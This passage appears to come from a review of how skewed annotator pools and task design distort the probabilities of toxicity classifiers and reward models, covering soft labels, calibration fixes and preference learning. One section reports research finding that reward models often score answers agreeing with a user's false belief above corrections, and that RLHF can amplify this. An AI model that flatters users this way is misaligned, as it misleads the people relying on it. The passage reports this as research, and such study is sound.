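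Type A is also more lenient than type B about every tweet. Real groups can disagree in both directions, as liberals and conservatives did in the study by Sap and colleagues. MCB could then be close to zero even if many individual probabilities were wrong. The simulation may therefore understate how much error an average can hide, although its largest values of *β* probably exaggerate the error in the average itself.

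The simulation also has no within-group selection, because the A votes in the pool come from the same rates as those in the A half of the population. Type alone determines how simulated annotators differ from one another, and the researchers know everyone's type. These are ideal conditions for the adjusted set. Eckman and colleagues point out that it is hard to know which traits of real annotators affect a given task, and that annotators sometimes give inaccurate answers about themselves. They also tested only yes-or-no labels and didn't measure how well the models served each type of person separately.

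### Follow-up work

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a version that replaces types A and B with real groups of annotators. Three later or parallel studies address parts of the question.

*NUTMEG* (2025) is another simulation, but its goal is to recover a minority group's true opinions from votes that include some spam. The researchers varied the group's share of the annotator pool from 10% to 50% and the number of votes per item from 3 to 15. The smaller the group, the more votes their method needed. One reason is that they assigned annotators to items at random, so some items had no minority votes. If the group makes up 10% of the pool, this happens to 73% of items with three votes and 21% of items with 15. Eckman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every tweet exactly three or six B votes, but few real datasets are this regular.

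Bisharat and colleagues compared real groups, men and women, in their study of cyberbullying on Instagram. They tested one shared model that preserves the split in the votes. It slightly lowered the squared error of the probabilities for both groups, by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women, but the gap between the groups hardly changed (0.037 against 0.038). As they note, a single model represents the pooled votes, so it can't show which group would call a given comment severe. The study measured how well one model fits each group, but didn't test what happens when a pool has too many men or women.

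In *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, Tahaei and Bergler (2025) worked with real annotators, giving a model each person's demographic traits so that it could predict that person's label. On a dataset of sexist posts, this classified posts better than standard methods, especially where annotators disagreed a lot. The approach could in principle show how a different mix of people would vote, but better classification doesn't establish that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

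A direct test could use existing votes. The public dataset behind the simulation, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, records each annotator's age, race, education and party, and whether they had been targeted by hateful behaviour online. Researchers could use Democrats and Republicans in place of types A and B, remove some of one party's votes from the training set, and measure how far the predictions move on the same tweets. Because each tweet has only 15 votes, they would have to choose groups large enough to have voted on nearly every tweet.

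## Which labels and tasks are most affected?

The same annotators can distort one label badly and another hardly at all. Suppose group A makes up half of the public but three quarters of the annotator pool. That imbalance of 25 percentage points is the same whether the annotators are looking for insults or for threats. What changes from label to label is *d*, the difference between the two groups' label rates for a given comment. With an ideal classifier, composition bias produces these errors:

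- average error per comment = 0.25 × average of |*d*|
- error in the overall label rate = 0.25 × |average of *d*|

The table applies the formulas to five invented labels.

| How the groups differ | Average error per comment | Error in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 points on half of the comments, always in the same direction | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| By 40 points on half of the comments, always in the same direction | 5 points | 5 points |
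| By 20 points on a tenth of the comments, always in the same direction | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| By 20 points on half of the comments, equally often in each direction | 2.5 points | 0 |
| By 40 points on one comment in a hundred, always in the same direction | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The effect is larger when the groups are further apart and when they dispute more comments. If one group applies the label more often to some comments and less often to others, these differences can cancel out in the overall rate. The last row is typical of a rare label. Most comments contain nothing like a threat, so hardly anyone applies the label and the groups have little to disagree about. But if the public would apply a label at an average rate of only 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points is a tenth of that rate.

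### Toxicity, insults and threats

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared five labels on the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. They recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

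The first two columns of figures below give the share of comments on which a pool's average score differed from the control pool's by at least one step. The other two give the pool's odds of applying the label, divided by the control pool's odds.

| | Large disagreement, African American pool | Large disagreement, LGBTQ pool | Odds ratio, African American pool | Odds ratio, LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
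| Toxicity | 12.4% | 12.5% | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Insult | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Identity attack | 5.7% | 6.2% | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Threats have the fewest large disagreements but the odds ratios furthest from 1. This is possible because odds ratios are relative. Suppose the control pool called 2% of comments threats. An odds ratio of 1.40 would put the African American pool at 2.8%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. If the control pool called 30% of comments insults, an odds ratio of 0.94 would put the African American pool at 28.7%, a larger difference of 1.3 points. A pool with too few African American raters would therefore barely change a threat classifier's average error, but it could noticeably change the number of threats the classifier predicts.

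The odds ratios for toxicity and insults are close to 1 partly because LGBTQ and control raters each applied these labels to some comments that the other group did not. "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" seemed toxic to four of the five control raters and none of the five LGBTQ raters, whereas all five LGBTQ raters and no control raters called a comment toxic that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the most extreme cases, but their charts of the differences between the groups are roughly symmetrical for every label.

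The counts of strong disagreements suggest that the control pool was slightly harsher than the African American pool. The control pool rated 7.2% of comments toxic in strong disagreement with the African American pool, which did the same for 4.5%. The paper presents these as shares of the disputed comments, but they make sense only as shares of all comments. On this scale, a gap of one step nearly always requires at least one pool to lean towards "toxic", so shares of the disputed comments would be much larger. The published odds ratio instead makes the control pool very slightly more lenient. Higher numbers on the rating scale meant *less* toxic, so the published odds ratios may point the wrong way, though the difference between the pools would be the same size either way.

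Chance accounts for some of the large disagreements. If 40% of a single group would call a comment toxic and the rest would call it not toxic, two panels of five from that group would still differ by at least one step about 10% of the time. The scales also make toxicity look more divisive than insults. Toxicity had four steps and the other labels had three, so one step was a smaller share of the toxicity scale. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned identity groups, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were identical. But 71% is only slightly above what one would expect, because the study was designed so that two thirds of its comments mentioned one of the groups.

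Goyal and colleagues probably made their three pools of raters more alike by selecting people who agreed with the same answers. Candidates had to get at least 75% of a set of test questions right, and the recruiting company chose the most accurate. The researchers kept ambiguous questions about the identity groups out of the test, which may have limited this effect.

Next, they trained three copies of BERT, the language model on which RoBERTa is based, each on one pool's votes. Each comment's label was the share of raters who called it toxic. The table shows four of the test comments on which a pool's model differed most from the control model.

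| Comment | Control model | Other pool's model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the idea that gay marriage is a sin | 0.52 | 0.12 (LGBTQ) |
| Jokes about adding more letters to "LGBTQ" | 0.34 | 0.66 (LGBTQ) |
| Says sarcastically that all black people are the same | 0.56 | 0.25 (African American) |
| Compares the numbers of homicides by black and white people | 0.18 | 0.39 (African American) |

This is some of the most direct evidence that real groups of annotators can produce different probabilities for the same comment, again in both directions. The gaps are much larger than the errors a typical mixed pool would cause. If control raters were overrepresented by 25 percentage points, a difference of 0.4 between the two groups' models would cause an error of about 0.1. Some of each gap may be random, since two models trained on different votes from the same pool would also disagree about some comments.

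Goyal and colleagues compared the models by ROC-AUC and didn't measure calibration. Which model scored highest depended on the test. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's model came first (0.79, against 0.75 for the control model and 0.71 for the African American pool's model). On ordinary news comments it came last (0.87, against 0.90 and 0.91 for the other two).

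They also checked whether the models ranked harmless comments containing an identity term below toxic comments without it. Compared with the control model, the LGBTQ pool's model did better for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American pool's model did better for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". So the choice of pool can matter a lot for comments containing a particular word, even if it hardly changes the average score.

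### Offensive language and hate speech

Much of the disagreement about abusive posts is over whether they are hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues examined the 950 HateXplain test posts on which the three annotators disagreed. In 545 of them, one or two annotators chose "normal", so the disagreement was about whether the post was abusive. In the other 405 (42.6%), all three chose an abusive label but disagreed about whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". Those 405 posts make up about a fifth of the test set.

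These disputes would not affect a classifier that puts both categories under "abusive", because all three annotators gave an abusive label. All of them affect a classifier for hate speech alone, because its probability depends on how many annotators have a low threshold for hate. A BERT model trained on majority labels still gave its chosen category an average probability of 0.71 on the disputed posts it got wrong.

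In HateXplain, annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts with the majority label "offensive", 51% of those labelled "hate speech" and 36% of those labelled "normal". Disagreement may be highest for "offensive" partly because it is the middle category. A stricter annotator can label such a post "hate speech" and a more lenient one can label it "normal", while the other two categories have only one neighbour each. The dataset has no information about its annotators' backgrounds, so it can't show whether the annotators who disagreed belong to different groups.

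A label can be less common than another but more disputed. In the tweets that Eckman and colleagues used, votes for hate speech were about half as common as votes for offensive language, but annotators split almost evenly on hate speech for more tweets (360) than they did on offensive language (267). The hate speech results in their simulation were erratic, so they don't show which label a skewed annotator pool would distort more.

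### Rating scales and labels with several categories

On a rating scale, two groups can have the same average and still disagree. Suppose everyone in group A gives a comment 3 out of 5, while half of group B gives it 1 and the other half gives it 5. Both averages are 3. But if the developer counts ratings of 4 and above as toxic, 0% of group A's ratings and 50% of group B's are toxic, so overrepresenting group A would lower the classifier's probability. If the developer counts 3 and above, the rates are 100% and 50%, and overrepresenting group A would raise it.

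Even when one set of people rates the same texts on several scales, different traits can matter for each. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five scales. All the prompts concerned gender. The researchers tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, with a personal baseline for each participant, and found these differences:

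| Scale | Groups with significantly different ratings |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men gave lower ratings than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men gave lower ratings than women |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51 to 60 gave lower ratings than people aged 18 to 30 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals, and Black participants higher ratings than White participants |
| Emotional awareness | The same two differences as for sensitivity |

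According to these results, a pool with too many men would make answers look less toxic and less biased, without much effect on helpfulness. Ali and colleagues report an 18% gender difference for toxicity. This probably means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher rating, since their statistical model estimates differences in odds. Kumar and colleagues found no significant gender difference for toxicity in a random mix of comments, so the difference may be specific to texts about gender.

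With several categories, the probabilities must add up to 1, so a skewed annotator pool moves probability from one category to another. Suppose the public would split 50% "hate speech", 40% "offensive" and 10% "normal" on a post, but the annotators have a higher threshold for hate speech and split 40%, 50% and 10%. A classifier that reproduces the annotators' split will rank "offensive" above "hate speech", even though its probability for "normal" is correct.

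The categories don't compete in this way if annotators can choose several at once. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. All three were women in their mid-twenties who were studying language technology or a related field, so annotators with very similar backgrounds can still disagree. One marked emotions in only 184 sentences, while the other two did so in 1,593 and 1,369. Ohman and Koufakou treated her blanks as missing answers, since counting them as "no emotion" would make a lack of effort look like a difference of opinion.

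Few of the available calibration results separate the annotators into groups. Bisharat and colleagues compared men and women, but didn't vary the make-up of the pool. Baan and colleagues treated all the annotators as a single group, as did Kohli, when studying natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators can disagree strongly on this task, as with the woman at the loom, but a skewed pool would distort the probabilities only if different groups tend to give different answers. Someone who weaves might well read the sentence about the loom differently, though it's less obvious why age or politics would matter.

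### Preferences between two answers

Developers also use subjective labels to train chatbots. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, and then adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher scores. The usual way to turn the scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry formula:

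probability that X is preferred to Y = *e*^(*r*ₓ) / (*e*^(*r*ₓ) + *e*^(*r*ᵧ))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, so the probability approaches the pool's rate of choosing X, just as a toxicity score approaches the pool label rate.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the correct probability for an answer as the population average of each person's probability of choosing it. A value of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people always choose X, or that everyone is torn and chooses X 70% of the time. An unrepresentative pool of annotators causes an error in the first case if the people who choose X are concentrated in certain groups, but not in the second, because everyone has the same rate.

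Preferences have no rare category to limit the error, and a skew in them can be invisible in the overall rate. If the order of the two answers is random, every group prefers the first one about half the time, so the average prediction is right for any pool, and only a pair-by-pair comparison can reveal the skew.

Averages can also hide differences in other kinds of choice. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the preferable action in a range of scenarios. People of different ages, genders and nationalities chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. This is evidence against a large difference between groups in one direction, but the groups could still have disagreed about individual scenarios in ways that cancelled out.

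A reward model can be miscalibrated even for its own annotator pool, because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y and 70% prefer Y to Z. A model that fits both figures must predict that 84% prefer X to Z, since the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the odds. If each person has a consistent ranking, the true share could be as low as 40%.

A representative pool also can't reveal how strongly people feel on average. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that with as few as two annotators and two answers, no method can always recover the average of people's reward scores, even from unlimited representative comparisons. For example, suppose one person values X over Y by 6 units and another values Y over X by 2. By the formula, they choose X 99.8% and 11.9% of the time, or 56% on average. Two people who both value X over Y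 by 0.23 units would also choose X 56% of the time. A score difference of 0.23 therefore gives the correct probability for both pairs of people, but the first pair's average difference is 2.

Errors in the scores can grow when developers use them to adjust a chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this process, in which the adjustment multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving X rather than Y by *e*^(*β*(*r*ₓ − *r*ᵧ)), where *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the answers' scores and *β* is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the public is evenly split, but 60% of the pool prefers X. The odds in the pool are 1.5 to 1, so with *β* = 5 the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A chatbot that gave each answer half of the time before the adjustment would then give X 88% of the time. With a representative pool, it would still give X 50% of the time.

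Shapira and colleagues studied chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. The public reward models they tested gave answers that agreed a higher average score than answers that corrected the user for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They suggest that some raters may share the user's mistake. If so, the problem would depend on who the raters are, but they didn't compare different groups of raters.

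Preferences between chatbots varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots in conversation. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks exaggerate small differences when many chatbots are about equally good, as they were in the lower part of this list. Even so, the differences by age matter because annotator pools can differ greatly from the public in age, as the shortage of older raters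 on MTurk shows.

Ali and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the annotator pool by fine-tuning seven small and medium-sized language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. These scores measure the models' behaviour after training, so they don't show whether a predicted preference probability would be calibrated for either group.

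*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven existing reward models with the opinions of different groups in public surveys. The models varied a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, particularly Americans from the South and people with less education. The study can't show whether the annotators caused this pattern, because it didn't vary who supplied the preferences, and the models were never trained to predict survey answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does measure the calibration of reward models, but on questions with one correct answer, so it doesn't cover differences of opinion between groups.

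### How the question changes the answers

Annotators can also give different labels because of how a developer asks the question. When Kern and colleagues collected the votes later used in the simulation, they separated this effect from the effect of who the annotators are by randomly assigning annotators to five versions of the task. Each version collected three votes per tweet.

| Version of the task | "Offensive" votes | "Hate speech" votes |
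|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest votes for each label, perhaps because some people ticked one box and moved on. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less often in the second round, possibly because of fatigue. The highest and lowest rates differ by about 7 points for each label. The shortage of religious raters in Kumar and colleagues' survey would shift the rate by at most 1.4 points for a comment with a 30% label rate. A poor layout could therefore distort label rates more than a fairly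 large demographic skew.

Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on the votes from each version. For offensive language, all five had a ROC-AUC between 0.85 and 0.87 on a shared test set. Their yes-or-no predictions differed more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models from the four two-screen versions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. The researchers didn't measure calibration, but a classifier reproduces the average of its training votes, so the single-screen model's average probability should be about 7 points lower than the last version's.

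Reweighting the annotators can't remove this kind of difference, because the five groups already had similar demographics. The share of the public that would call a tweet offensive also depends on the layout of the question, so a developer has to choose both the population and how to ask the question before calibration is well defined.

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and these models are even more sensitive than people to the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the model judged both labels together, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. Leaving out the designs that asked for confidence, which the human annotators never had to give, the standard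 deviation of the label rate across designs was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people. The comparison isn't exact, since the human versions didn't include batches of six tweets. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of "offensive" votes from people by 6 points but raised it by almost 3 points for the models, so a design's effect on people doesn't reliably predict its effect on a language model.

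The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of the tweets and GPT-4o mini to 39.8%. Choosing a language model therefore affects the labels much as choosing an annotator pool does, and asking the same model again doesn't correct its errors, because they repeat. Agreement between repeated runs was high (a median of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but it fell to 0.76 between designs and 0.54 between a model and the majority of people. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to human opinion. Reiter and colleagues compared it with individual people's votes and found an ECE of 0.22 for offensive language. They did not train classifiers on these labels, so it is still unknown how much of the variation would reach a classifier's probabilities.

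How well a language model given a demographic profile can fill in for missing annotators depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that on offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the less they resembled the real group's ratings (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, higher ratings brought the model closer to the group (0.75), mainly because its ratings had started out too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the model's politeness ratings in the direction in which the real group differed from everyone else.

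## Does keeping every annotator's label solve the problem?

Keeping every label solves only half of it. A classifier's error on a comment has two parts:

output − population label rate = (output − pool label rate) + (pool label rate − population label rate)

A classifier trained on majority labels learns how a panel of annotators would vote, which moves its output away from the share of the pool that would say yes. Training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label, brings the output back to that share. The gap between the pool's share and the population's comes from who is in the pool, so no way of storing the pool's votes can close it.

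The simulation by Eckman and colleagues is direct evidence that keeping every label does not solve the problem. They trained all their networks on individual votes rather than majority labels, and the skewed pools still made the average prediction for offensive language up to about 12 percentage points too low. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on vote shares, and the models for different pools still gave the same comment very different scores.

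Most research on soft labels can't detect such a gap, because the same annotators supply both the training labels and the reference. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, teams predicted the vote shares for each item, and the organisers scored these predictions against the shares among each dataset's own annotators. A team could therefore get a perfect score by reproducing the vote shares of a skewed pool.

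### Training on vote shares

Soft labels do help a model match its own annotator pool. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on majority labels and on vote shares, with ten runs of each. For all three datasets, they compared the classifiers' predictions with the vote shares of the dataset's own annotators.

| | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares |
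|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H (photos, mostly ambiguous) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The paper reports an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photos alone. The falls in the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

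Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. This is reasonable if the target population is the annotators, but if it is the public, the argument holds only when the annotators resemble the public. Of these three datasets, POPQUORN is the only one whose annotators are known to have been recruited to match a population's sex, age and race.

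Developers can make majority labels less extreme without collecting extra votes by using label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. Kohli found that on ChaosNLI, the best amount of smoothing achieved more than half of the reduction in KL divergence that vote shares did. But smoothing treats every item alike. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with vote shares and never above 0.49 with smoothing, about the same as with plain majority labels. Both results again use the dataset's own 100 annotators per item as the reference.

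Extra votes can also improve a model by changing which label has the majority. To separate this from the effect of training on vote shares, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 Prolific participants relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. They compared networks trained on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new vote shares. They conclude that relabelling alone accounts for a substantial part of the gain in accuracy, and that the main benefit of vote shares is better calibration on the images that divide people, measured against the new annotators' vote shares.

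Some of their images were blends of two digits, with labels that a computer model had generated. People's majority label differed from the model's on about a third of these. The next figures come from the blended images that divided people, and show how often the most accurate type of network agreed with the generated labels:

- trained on the generated labels: 88%
- trained on people's majority labels: 57%
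- trained on people's vote shares: 59%

Changing who supplied the labels moved the result by about 30 points, while keeping the vote shares moved it by only 2 or 3. A computer model is an extreme example of an unrepresentative annotator, and identifying digits involves little opinion, but few other experiments vary the source of the labels and the use of vote shares separately.

### Correcting a finished model

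A developer who has a model trained on majority labels may not need to retrain it. Temperature scaling can reduce the model's overconfidence, but Tao and colleagues show that the temperature is too low when it is fitted to majority labels.

Suppose the model gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.8, and 70% of the annotators call it toxic. The penalty measured against the vote share is lowest at a score of 0.7, which requires a temperature of about 1.64. If the penalty is measured against the majority label instead, it keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so this comment pulls the temperature down, and only comments that the model gets wrong pull it up. The resulting compromise leaves the model too confident about divided comments, and the error tends to grow with disagreement.

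In the artificial dataset with one cluster split 70–30, the fitted temperature was 0.62, so the correction made the model more confident. As a result, its ECE fell when measured against majority labels but rose to 9.64% against the annotators' votes. Tao and colleagues also fitted two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, to majority labels, and both gave an ECE of about 9.7% against the votes.

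The table shows ECE against individual votes on real images and sentences. The "flexible map" recalculates each label's raw score from all the labels' raw scores.

| | Reference votes | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to vote shares | Flexible map fitted to vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photos) | About 51 people per photo | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 people per pair | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
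| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9 simulated dermatologists | 18.72% | 9.76% | 8.35% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5 simulated annotators | 22.25% | 5.13% | 3.94% |

The researchers tested two models on each dataset, and the table shows one of them. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, fitting the flexible map to vote shares gave an ECE 55% to 87% lower than fitting the temperature to majority labels. Among the combinations with real annotators, the range was 71% to 84%.

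A single vote per item is enough to fit the temperature. On the photos, one randomly drawn vote each gave a temperature of 3.17 and an ECE of 1.53%, compared with 3.18 and 1.51% with all the votes. The temperature is one number estimated from thousands of items, so the randomness of individual votes averages out. For this purpose, one random vote per photo is much better than the majority of 51. But the vote must come from a randomly chosen annotator, and these experiments drew annotators only from the dataset's own pool. If a pool is skewed, using one vote per item reproduces the skew as much as using all 51.

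Single votes can also train a model from scratch. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew a new vote for each photo in CIFAR-10H at every pass through the data. Averaged over many draws, the penalty is the same as with soft labels. The ECE was 0.019 with either method, compared with 0.070 for majority labels. When the researchers kept the same vote for each photo for 50 passes, the log loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because the network had time to memorise it. The reference here also came from CIFAR-10H's annotators.

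### Severity of cyberbullying

Bisharat and colleagues applied these corrections to abusive comments. They trained a model to grade Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying and compared its probabilities with the votes of five MTurk workers per comment. They used the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares, averaged over comments.

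| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, uncorrected | 0.294 |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| With a flexible map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| With a flexible map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Retrained on vote shares, with the same kind of map | 0.137 |
| Estimated floor from sampling noise | 0.069 |

The floor is the score of a model that predicts exactly how the whole pool would vote, and a model given only the text may not be able to reach it. Most of the improvement comes from reducing the model's overconfidence, which doesn't require vote shares. Retraining on vote shares without a map gave a score of 0.155, which is worse than adding the map without retraining.

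The flexible map has only 12 parameters (nine weights and three constants), so fitting it also takes very little data per comment. In that comparison, it scored 0.146 whether it was fitted to one vote per comment or all five.

The vote shares helped less on two other datasets. The next table shows what percentage of the gap between the uncorrected model and the noise floor each method closed, with each dataset's own annotators as the reference.

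| | Temperature | Map fitted to vote shares | Retraining on vote shares, with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram (severity) | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC (irony) | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 27% | 22% | 32% |

So correcting overconfidence helped everywhere, but the additional gain from the map appeared only on Instagram. Retraining added 3 to 10 points.

The corrected models were still poor at identifying which comments divide people. For the model trained on vote shares, the correlation between confidence and annotator disagreement was 0.12 before the correction and 0.14 after it. Kohli's much better result came from data with 100 votes per item. Five votes are a noisy measure of disagreement, which may explain some of the difference.

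An Instagram comment counted as cyberbullying if at least three of the five workers thought so, and the researchers then set aside any votes for "not cyberbullying". The reference shares therefore exclude the most lenient workers, up to two on each comment. The researchers also note that the workers may judge severity differently from the people whom the comments attacked.

The same paper's comparison of men and women uses data from EPIC, not Instagram. Men called 32.3% of the items ironic and women 30.4%, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of items. Some of those disagreements are surely due to chance, because few people of each sex rated each item. If the rest reflect real differences of opinion, a pool with too many men would give nearly the right overall rate of irony but the wrong probability for many individual items. A single model trained on every vote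 would then learn those wrong probabilities.

### Three to five votes, and the option to abstain

Many datasets have only a few votes per item, and earlier evidence suggested that soft labels help little in such cases. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on about 42,000 posts from HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, with one to five votes each. Soft labels only slightly improved calibration and the match to the votes compared with majority labels. Both were measured against the same few annotators who had labelled each post. The model often remained highly confident about posts on which annotators disagreed.

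Kohli found a much larger benefit from few votes. On ChaosNLI, three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 gave, and on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, three gave 90% of the improvement that 58 gave. The results may differ partly because Kohli compared predictions with the votes of 100 people, or about 70 for the conversations, while Khurana and colleagues had votes from at most five, and the noise in so few votes can hide an improvement.

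Khurana and colleagues also computed their soft labels differently, using the softmax formula instead of plain vote shares. The softmax turns a 2–1 split into 0.73 and a 3–0 vote into 0.95. It also turns a single vote into 0.73, so a post that only one person had labeled looked as disputed as one that had split three people.

They proposed letting the model abstain instead. A second system estimates how a crowd would vote on a post, and the original model answers only if its probabilities are close to that estimate. For hate speech, the crowd was 24 annotators from two other datasets, each of whom had labelled more than 2,000 posts. The researchers trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the networks' predictions. They also made the model more likely to abstain when its probabilities were close to even, because otherwise it would answer whenever it and the crowd were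 equally unsure.

On the original test posts, this worked about as well as abstaining when the model's confidence was low, but it worked better on three unfamiliar datasets. On HateCheck, the average accuracy over all possible amounts of abstaining rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Annotators from one source gave the best results on two of the datasets and those from the other source on the third, and the researchers report the better set in each case. The composition of the crowd therefore affects which posts the model abstains on. Abstaining leaves the probabilities the model assigns to the remaining posts unchanged.

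### Combining votes into a single answer

Some developers keep every vote and use a statistical method to combine them into a probability for each label. The best-known method, Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and uses those estimates to weight their votes.

Suppose five annotators are each right four times out of five, their mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If four say "toxic" and one says "not toxic", the odds of "toxic" are 4⁴ to 4, or 64 to 1. That is a probability of 98.5%, compared with a vote share of 80%.

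*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such probabilities match the single label that each dataset treats as true for each item, across 39 datasets labelled by people. On average, vote shares were underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0%, and Dawid–Skene was overconfident, with an ECE of 13.6%. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid–Skene's ECE to 5.9% but that of vote shares only to 10.6%.

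Vote shares look underconfident because they are being compared with a true answer. With many annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the winning label gets about 80% of the votes on every item but is almost always correct. Singer and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, vote shares from a growing crowd become calibrated only if the annotators are almost always right. This result matters for questions with a true answer, such as which animal a photo shows. But if the label is subjective and 80% of people find a comment toxic, the correct probability is 80%, and Dawid–Skene's 98.5% would be too high by almost 19 points.

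Such methods could even worsen the distortion from a skewed pool. If older annotators are stricter and the pool contains few of them, Dawid–Skene will tend to treat their extra "toxic" votes as mistakes and give them less weight. The overrepresented group then has more influence on the labels than its share of the votes would give it.

### An exact fit to the wrong people

Suppose older adults make up half of the public but a quarter of the annotator pool, and 90% of older adults and 50% of younger adults would label a certain kind of comment "offensive". The pool label rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the population label rate is 0.70. An ideal classifier's output depends on whose votes it is trained on and how the developer stores them.

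| Training labels | Output | Distance from pool label rate | Distance from population label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, majority of five votes | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Pool, every vote | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
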